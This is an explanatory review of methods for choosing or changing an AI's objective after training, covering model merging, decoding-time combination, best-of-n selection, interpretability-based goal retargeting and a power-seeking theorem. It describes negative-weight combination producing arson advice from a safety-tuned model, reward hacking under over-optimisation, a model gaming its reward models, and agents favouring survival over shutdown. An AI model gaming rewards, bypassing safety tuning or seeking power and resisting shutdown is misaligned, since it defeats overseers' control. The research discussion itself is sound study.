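Suppose two models both start with "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time. After "Yes", they continue in the same way. After "No", there are two possible continuations, to which one model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. If we combine the models by taking the square root of the product of their probabilities for each whole answer, we get 0.5 for the "Yes" answer and 0.15 for each "No" answer, so "Yes" should have a probability of 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. Combining the models one token at a time gives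 "Yes" a probability of 50%.

### Averaging the parameters

An older and cheaper approach combines the networks themselves. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, tune one copy of a network on each reward, then average the copies' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …

After training, the user can set each λ to the weight of the corresponding reward, or try several mixtures on sample prompts and keep the best. The result is a single network of the original size, so each answer takes no more computation than one from the original network.

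Averaging two networks need not give a sensible third one. For example, one network might multiply two internal numbers, 2 × 3, and another might get the same result from −2 × −3, but their average would compute 0 × 0. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar failure in the attention layers of language models.

Rame and colleagues therefore require all the copies to start from the same pretrained network, so that their parameters stay close together. They also assume that an averaged network scores at least the copies' average on every reward. This held in their tests with the language model LLaMA-7B. On one news summarisation task, the set of averaged networks fell short of an ideal point by 0.367, compared with 0.340 for models retrained for each weighting. On summaries of Reddit posts, averaging was slightly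 ahead, at 1.176 against 1.186.

Even when averaging works smoothly, it can miss the best solution. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with only two parameters, x and y:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). Averaging these points equally gives (2, 0), where the mean of the two rewards is −3.5. The mean is highest at (2, −0.6), where it is −2.6. The second reward is more sensitive to y, so the best y is closer to −1 than to 1. Averaging the two points with other weights can raise the mean reward to at most about −2.86.

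To fix this, Xie and colleagues tune each network on a mixture of rewards instead of a single one. In the example, one solution is best for a 60/40 mixture and the other for 40/60. Averaging the two solutions gives about (2, −0.58), which is almost perfect. For a different balance, the program finds the combination of the two mixtures that matches the user's weights.

### Combining predictions during generation

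Shi and colleagues' method, multi-objective decoding, keeps the tuned models separate and applies the product formula at each token. Each model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program picks the token with the highest weighted product of these probabilities. The user can change the weights for each answer.

This takes more computation and memory than averaging, because every tuned model has to be in memory and process every token. If the models differ only in small add-on sets of parameters, they can share the rest. The models must divide text into the same tokens, but they don't need the same size or architecture. The formula's guarantee also depends on each model being the best one for its own reward. Shi and colleagues prove that the loss stays small if the models are close to this ideal and have not moved far from the reference model. The error from working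 one token at a time remains, and they acknowledge that it may make the answers worse.

In a test with three equally weighted objectives, multi-objective decoding earned 12.8% more reward than averaging parameters. It also did better than averaging on each pair of objectives for a helpful assistant, but it did worse than retrained models when balancing harmlessness against humour.

Shi and colleagues also combined a coding model with two general models almost twice its size. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the combination scored 45.1 on a coding test, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone, and produced less toxic text. With nearly equal weights, it scored 22.0 on the coding test, lower than any of the three models alone. The formula doesn't strictly cover this case, because the models had different starting points and the coding model was never tuned on a reward.

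The formula also allows negative weights, as long as the weights add up to 1. In one experiment, the user gave a model tuned for helpfulness a weight of 5 and one tuned for safety a weight of −4. The harmlessness score fell from −8.3 for the helpful model alone to −14.9 for the combination, which gave enthusiastic advice about arson. Anyone who can set the weights freely can use a safety-tuned model this way to produce unsafe answers, so developers who offer this choice have to limit the range.

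### Compared with retraining

In theory, no method can beat a model tuned perfectly for the user's chosen weights. Real training is imperfect, so methods that use less compute sometimes outperform tuned models.

Xie and colleagues compared the methods on two trade-offs between rewards for an assistant and one for summaries. They measured the area of possible scores that each method covered, where a larger area is better. Averaging parameters scored 1.06 and 1.12 on the assistant trade-offs and 0.61 on summaries. Multi-objective decoding scored 1.08, 1.09 and 0.62, so running several models for every token brought almost no benefit here, in contrast to Shi and colleagues' results. Bone Soups scored 1.24, 1.24 and 1.12.

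On a question-answering task with three objectives (factuality, relevance and completeness), the retrained models were better than simple averaging at every trade-off. Bone Soups was better than both. Xie and colleagues used reward models and GPT-4, not human raters, to judge the answers.

A more recent comparison suggests that much of the remaining gap comes from combining models after training. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a single model with the reward weights given in its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Their method, MAESTRO, resembles the networks that take a task vector as input, and its results also depend on which tasks are used in training. Training mostly on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness but badly for humour and helpfulness, so MAESTRO keeps shifting training towards the weights for which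 the model's reward is currently lowest.

The table shows each method's weighted reward, first averaged over 11 settings of the weights and then at the worst setting.

| Method | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Concise and faithful summaries | Training time for the first pair (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.98 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 0.35 | 0.33 / −0.27 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 1.12 / 0.41 | 1.23 / 0.67 | 0.65 / −0.18 | at least 18.8 |
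| MAESTRO | 1.32 / 0.76 | 1.51 / 1.08 | 0.60 / −0.28 | 9.0 |

Retraining a model for each of the 11 settings took 101.9 GPU hours. In Lee and colleagues' plots, MAESTRO matched or exceeded these retrained models on the assistant tasks. MAESTRO's advantage over Bone Soups disappeared on summaries, where the two objectives hardly conflict. Lee and colleagues left out one optional step of Bone Soups because the published code tuned it on data that overlapped with the training set.

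MAESTRO can handle some objectives it was not trained on. A model trained on one pair of objectives responded to weights for another pair when only the prompt changed. The scores of its answers covered a range four to five times as wide as the untuned model's with the same prompts. Both studies mostly used LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, so they don't show how large the gaps would be for current models.

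### Sampling many answers

The simplest way to postpone choosing the reward is best-of-n selection, which means sampling n answers from one model, scoring them all and keeping the best. The user can choose any reward that scores a finished answer, even one that nobody had thought of during training. For instance, the reward could be the lower of an answer's helpfulness and harmlessness scores rather than a weighted sum of them.

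The computation required grows with n, because choosing from 100 answers means writing and scoring all 100. The method also works only if the model sometimes writes a good answer. If 1% of its answers are good, 100 samples will include at least one good answer 63% of the time. If only one in 10,000 is good, the chance is about 1%.

Selection can therefore help one model much more than another with the same average reward. A model that always scores 0.5 gains nothing from extra samples, while the best of four samples from a model that scores 0 or 1 with equal probability averages 0.94.

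Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, point out that ordinary tuning can make rare, excellent answers even rarer, because it maximises the average reward. Their alternative, TailRL, gives extra weight to high rewards that the model seldom reaches. For a reward between 0 and 1, it maximises

average over all thresholds t of ln(probability that the reward exceeds t)

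Best-of-n selection leaves the choice of reward until the text is generated, but the model's earlier training still determines which answers are available. When the task was to make programs run faster, models tuned with two standard methods ended up copying the original program. The best of 1,024 attempts by a model tuned with TailRL ran 7.7 times as fast as the original.

### When harder selection makes answers worse

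As the number of sampled answers, n, rises, the expected score of the selected answer on the chosen reward never falls. But if that reward is a flawed proxy for quality, the answer's true quality can fall. This is over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking that can happen without further training.

Suppose 99% of a model's answers have a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1% are worthless, but a flaw in the reward model gives each a score of 2. The selected answer is good only if none of the n samples is one of these worthless answers, which happens with probability 0.99ⁿ. In that case, its average quality is n/(n + 1).

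| Answers sampled | Average proxy score of the selected answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.63 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

True quality peaks at about ten samples and then falls sharply, while the proxy score keeps rising. A user who sees only the proxy score would conclude that more sampling always helps.

During training, the penalty for diverging from the reference model limits this problem. When selecting among n sampled answers, keeping n small also limits it, because the selected answers' divergence from the original model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten samples and 3.6 for 100. But the best n depends on how common the flawed answers are, which the user usually doesn't know.

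*Swiss-Knife* (2026) proposes selecting answers by comparing them instead of taking the one with the highest score. It proves that a small corruption of the rewards can then change the selection only by a limited amount, a guarantee that taking the highest score lacks. The method outperformed five others in tests of how well they balance several objectives.

A simpler way to soften the selection shows why this might help. Suppose the program in the example above samples 100 answers and picks one at random from the ten with the highest scores. On average, only one of the ten is worthless, so the expected true quality is about 0.85 instead of 0.36. This works because the errors are rare. If the reward model overrated most of the top ten, picking among them at random would not help.

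Another precaution is to check the answers with a reward model that wasn't used to produce them. Lee and colleagues did this for models that had already been tuned. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context, which learns to write answers that match target scores given in the prompt, did far worse than it had under the original reward models. It had apparently learned to write the kind of answers that those particular models scored highly. A user who selects answers with a single reward model runs the same risk, although this experiment tested training rather than best-of-n selection.

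### Steering a network defender

Combining policies after training also works outside language. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, trained agents to defend a simulated computer network against an attacker. The training reward left out three kinds of critical server: those that mattered for confidentiality, integrity or availability. The researchers then asked the agents to protect these servers.

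To steer an agent, they mix its action probabilities with those of a second policy, which favours actions that serve the chosen priority:

π(a) = (1 − α) × π_trained(a) + α × π_priority(a)

Someone can change α or the priority at any time. This formula adds the policies' probabilities, whereas multi-objective decoding multiplies them. If one policy gives an action a probability of 0, multiplying rules that action out, but adding with α = 0.5 gives it half the probability it has under the other policy. In a third version, the agent follows its original policy until it sees that an attacker has affected a critical server, then switches fully to the priority policy until the server is safe.

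For comparison, Mujtaba and colleagues also trained new agents with a bonus for serving each priority. The table lists a measure of damage to the critical servers and then the reward for the original task. Lower damage and rewards closer to 0 are better. Runs on the larger network are longer, so rewards can be compared only within a row.

| Priority | Machines | Original agent | Steered, α = 0.5 | Switching | Retrained |
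|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 16 | 0.61 / −588 | 0.29 / −991 | 0.28 / −970 | 0.27 / −723 |
| Confidentiality | 46 | 0.59 / −2,102 | 0.31 / −3,655 | 0.31 / −3,264 | 0.32 / −3,136 |
| Availability | 16 | 0.61 / −588 | 0.15 / −1,947 | 0.08 / −1,842 | 0.01 / −1,146 |
| Availability | 46 | 0.59 / −2,102 | 0.14 / −11,627 | 0.08 / −11,206 | 0.48 / −2,974 |

Retraining was the better choice on the small network. On the larger one, it largely failed for availability, where the agent had the most servers to protect. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus became too rare for the agent to learn from. They retrained with the same settings they had used for the original agents, so better settings might have prevented some of the failure.

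Steering still protected the servers, but it made the reward for the original task more than five times as bad. Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise another measure, the share of steps on which the agent takes an action that serves the priority. Steering scores about 0.5 on this measure at α = 0.5 for every network size, but that result follows almost directly from the formula, so the damage figures are more informative.

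The priority policy scores each action only by its immediate effect on the critical servers, so it cannot plan several steps ahead. The switching agent reacts only after an attack has succeeded, while an agent trained on the priority could in principle learn to prevent the attack.

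## Changing the goal inside a trained network: the "retarget the search" proposal

Agents that accept a goal or a task vector train with many of them. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth suggests a way to redirect a network that has learned to pursue one objective without such training, by finding where it stores its goal and writing in a different one.

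### The proposal and its assumptions

The proposal relies on interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent. Researchers would first find the network's concept of what people want, such as "what the user intends". They would then find the internal process that searches for plans and make it search for plans that fit that concept.

A satnav already works this way. Its route-finding program is separate from the destination, so the driver can type in a new address and leave the rest alone. For the proposal to work on a neural network, four things have to be true:

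- Training has produced a general search process inside the network.
- That process is separate enough from the rest of the network for researchers to isolate it.
- It has a target that they can overwrite.
- The network represents the wanted concept well enough to serve as the target.

Wentworth states the first and last of these as assumptions. The other two are implicit in his description of the search as "retargetable".

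If all four hold, Wentworth argues, the method eliminates the "inner alignment" problem, which is that a trained network may pursue a different goal from the one its reward expresses. People would still have to pick the right goal, and he doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects researchers would have to express the target in the network's internal language, and reset it repeatedly during training, before a misaligned system could emerge.

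Pointing to a concept might be easier than writing a reward, but the network must already have the concept. The CoastRunners agent earned points by circling a lagoon, so its reward gave it little incentive to learn the concept of finishing the race.

### Steering a maze-solving network

The closest experiment is in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. The reward was correct, but both behaviors had led to the cheese during training.

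Mini and colleagues found that the network reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Its choice depended partly on the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, even after they accounted for the number of steps. A shortest-route planner's choice would depend only on the number of steps.

They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of the channels, the location of the high values changed with the location of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the values in these channels with those from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the network's preferred action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the replacement values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, it changed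 in 11%. The second figure would be close to 0 if the channels carried only the cheese's location.

Next, they tried to send the network to places of their choice by raising a single number in one channel, at the spot corresponding to the target. They measured success by the average probability of each correct step along the shortest path of t steps:

(π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

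This is a geometric mean, so long paths don't score lower just for being long. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the score averaged 0.647 over all target squares when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the chance of taking ten correct steps in a row is about 2.6%, although an agent that makes a wrong turn can go back and still arrive. The agent was harder to steer to squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese.

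Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the layer's values with cheese in the maze minus its values without it. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding it did not make the network seek cheese more.

These results show partial control over where the network goes, but the edits seem to change where it detects cheese rather than what it pursues. The 11 channels hold a location, so editing them offers no obvious way to set a different kind of goal, such as visiting every dead end. The researchers also did not find a part of the network that compares routes, let alone one they could separate from the rest.

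### Plans inside other networks

Later work gives better evidence that a trained network can contain a search process. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a network plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The network's training didn't include an explicit planning algorithm, yet some of its channels store future moves, and the connections between them encode how each move changes a position. The network extends plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a plan runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another route can take over.

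Researchers can also overwrite such plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they edited a Sokoban agent's internal representations to make it follow a plan they had chosen. Depending on the layer, this worked 90 to 99% of the time for the agent's own route and 56 to 81% of the time for a box's route. The agent was still playing Sokoban, however, and the researchers supplied the plan rather than giving it a new goal and letting it work out the moves.

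*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes a direct attempt at this in Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent, a network with 5 million parameters, had trained for a billion steps. The author looked inside the network for a representation of the agent's current goal, such as the next item it would gather. Simple classifiers could predict these goals from the network's internal values, but classifiers given the raw observations did just as well. The author failed to steer the agent towards other goals using what the classifiers had learned.

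Changing the network's parameters worked better. The author trained a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a new reward, such as one only for killing cows, then transferred the parameters that had changed most to the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of them was enough to match the retrained copy. The author interprets this to mean that the agent has separate reflexes for different goals and no general long-term reasoning to redirect. This method also needs a new reward and training run for every goal, which deferral is meant to avoid.

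The evidence that a network's target can be edited is stronger for robot models that take instructions in words. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and edited one layer of the network. Four of the five models they discuss then carried out the chosen task. However, the researchers computed each edit from runs in which the robot had received the real instruction, and did not test whether an edit could override a competing instruction. These models had also learned to accept goals during training, so they already had a way to represent them internally.

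### Objections and replies

In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubts that a capable system would rely mainly on search, because a system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so its success depends mostly on generating good candidates. Suppose a warehouse robot proposes ten routes, all chosen for speed, and someone changes its goal to keeping off the wet floor. If all ten routes cross the wet patch, the robot will cross it whichever route it picks.

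Wentworth replies that a system can automatically generate useful shortcuts for new goals. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use straight-line distance as a rough guide to any destination. He expects general systems to learn shortcuts that depend on the environment but not on the goal.

Shah also asks which search to retarget. A system might call the same search process repeatedly for small problems, such as finding a screwdriver, while another part decides what to look for. Wentworth would change only the "outermost call", the search for the overall goal, and let the system set its own subgoals. Shah accepts that a network could work this way, but still expects real systems to be more closely adapted to the tasks they were trained on.

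Another commenter uses the chess program Stockfish to argue that a redirected system would be weak. Much of Stockfish's strength comes from rules of thumb for judging who is likely to win. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, these rules would be useless, and its table of solved endgames would have to be recomputed. Redirected systems might then lose out to ones that kept their original goals. Wentworth answers that such specialised systems are not the general ones that pose most of the risk. That answer seems hasty, because a general system can also be much better at some goals than others.

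The Craftax result supports Shah's view, while the Sokoban network shows that training can produce something close to search. Neither system is general enough to settle the argument.

A later objection is that a new goal might not last. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth still intends to retarget the search, but a commenter there argues that values are spread throughout a mind, with no single slot for an ultimate goal. If a person's brain were edited to make them spend 50 years alone on an island working on one maths problem, the commenter argues, they would eventually ask why they were doing it. Removing the ability to ask would probably also remove the open-ended curiosity they need to solve the problem.

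Another commenter replies that people can plan for goals they don't have almost as well as for their own, which suggests that planning is separable from values, at least for short periods. The critic agrees about short periods. Wentworth had made a similar point in 2022, listing jobs a colleague had taken on, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. But people have their own reasons for taking on such jobs, and can also have their own reasons for dropping them.

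The network may also lack the wanted concept or have only a vague version of it. *The pointer resolution problem* (2024) argues that a network may have concepts for what people care about, but very fuzzy ones. A commenter on the 2025 update adds that ideas such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work, so an AI might not form them in the same way. Wentworth thinks the main thing his plan still needs is a better theory of abstraction.

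### When most goals favour keeping options open

Even if people could redirect a system at will, most of the goals they could give it might lead to some of the same behaviour. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a result about this. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing some setting, such as its reward function, reliably changes which outcomes it chooses. A retargetable decision-maker doesn't need an internal search process.

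Their first example is a simplified Pac-Man. If he goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can finish at a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and he picks the one with the highest value.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | die |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | die |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | survive |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | survive |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | survive |
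| 0 | 5 | 10 | survive |

He survives in four of the six cases because two of the three outcomes require him to be alive.

In general, let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let θ be the setting that someone can change. The "orbit" of θ contains every setting that results from shuffling its values among the outcomes. Suppose that for each orbit there are n shuffles that turn every setting favouring A into one favouring B, and that the new settings are all allowed and all different. Then, in every orbit,

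number of settings favouring B ≥ n × number of settings favouring A

The proof is a counting argument in which each setting that favours A is matched with n settings of its own that favour B. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2 because one shuffle swaps the ghost's value with the cherry's and the other swaps it with the apple's. If a robot could end its shift switched off or at any of 99 shelves, and all 100 outcomes had different rewards, being switched off would be best in only 1% of the shuffles.

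Turner and Tadepalli describe a policy as power-seeking if it moves to states from which an agent could do well under a wide range of reward functions. Staying alive and gaining resources usually qualify. The theorem doesn't require the agent to choose perfectly, but the agent must be capable enough to reach the outcomes in B. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can reach far more final screens by leaving the first room than by staying in it. The learning algorithm DQN never leaves that room under any of the rewards they consider, but an algorithm that explores better can learn to leave under most of them. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect stronger training methods to produce more power-seeking, though they call parts of this argument speculative.

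An agent that accepts any reward after training is meant to be retargetable, so the result could apply to it too. But "most" refers to a count of shuffled settings, and people don't choose rewards by shuffling. An owner who gives the highest reward to switching off on request has deliberately picked one of the rare settings. The result also doesn't show whether training instils the goal that the reward expresses, and in the maze network training failed to do so.

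The optimisation criterion matters as well. In the Pac-Man example, only the final outcome counts, however long it takes to reach. Suppose instead that the discount factor γ is 0.9, the ghost is one step away and each fruit is ten steps away. With values of 5 for the ghost and 10 for the cherry, dying is worth 4.5 and the cherry 3.49. Pac-Man dies in four of the six cases, and the theorem no longer applies, because swapping the values of the ghost and a fruit doesn't always change his choice.
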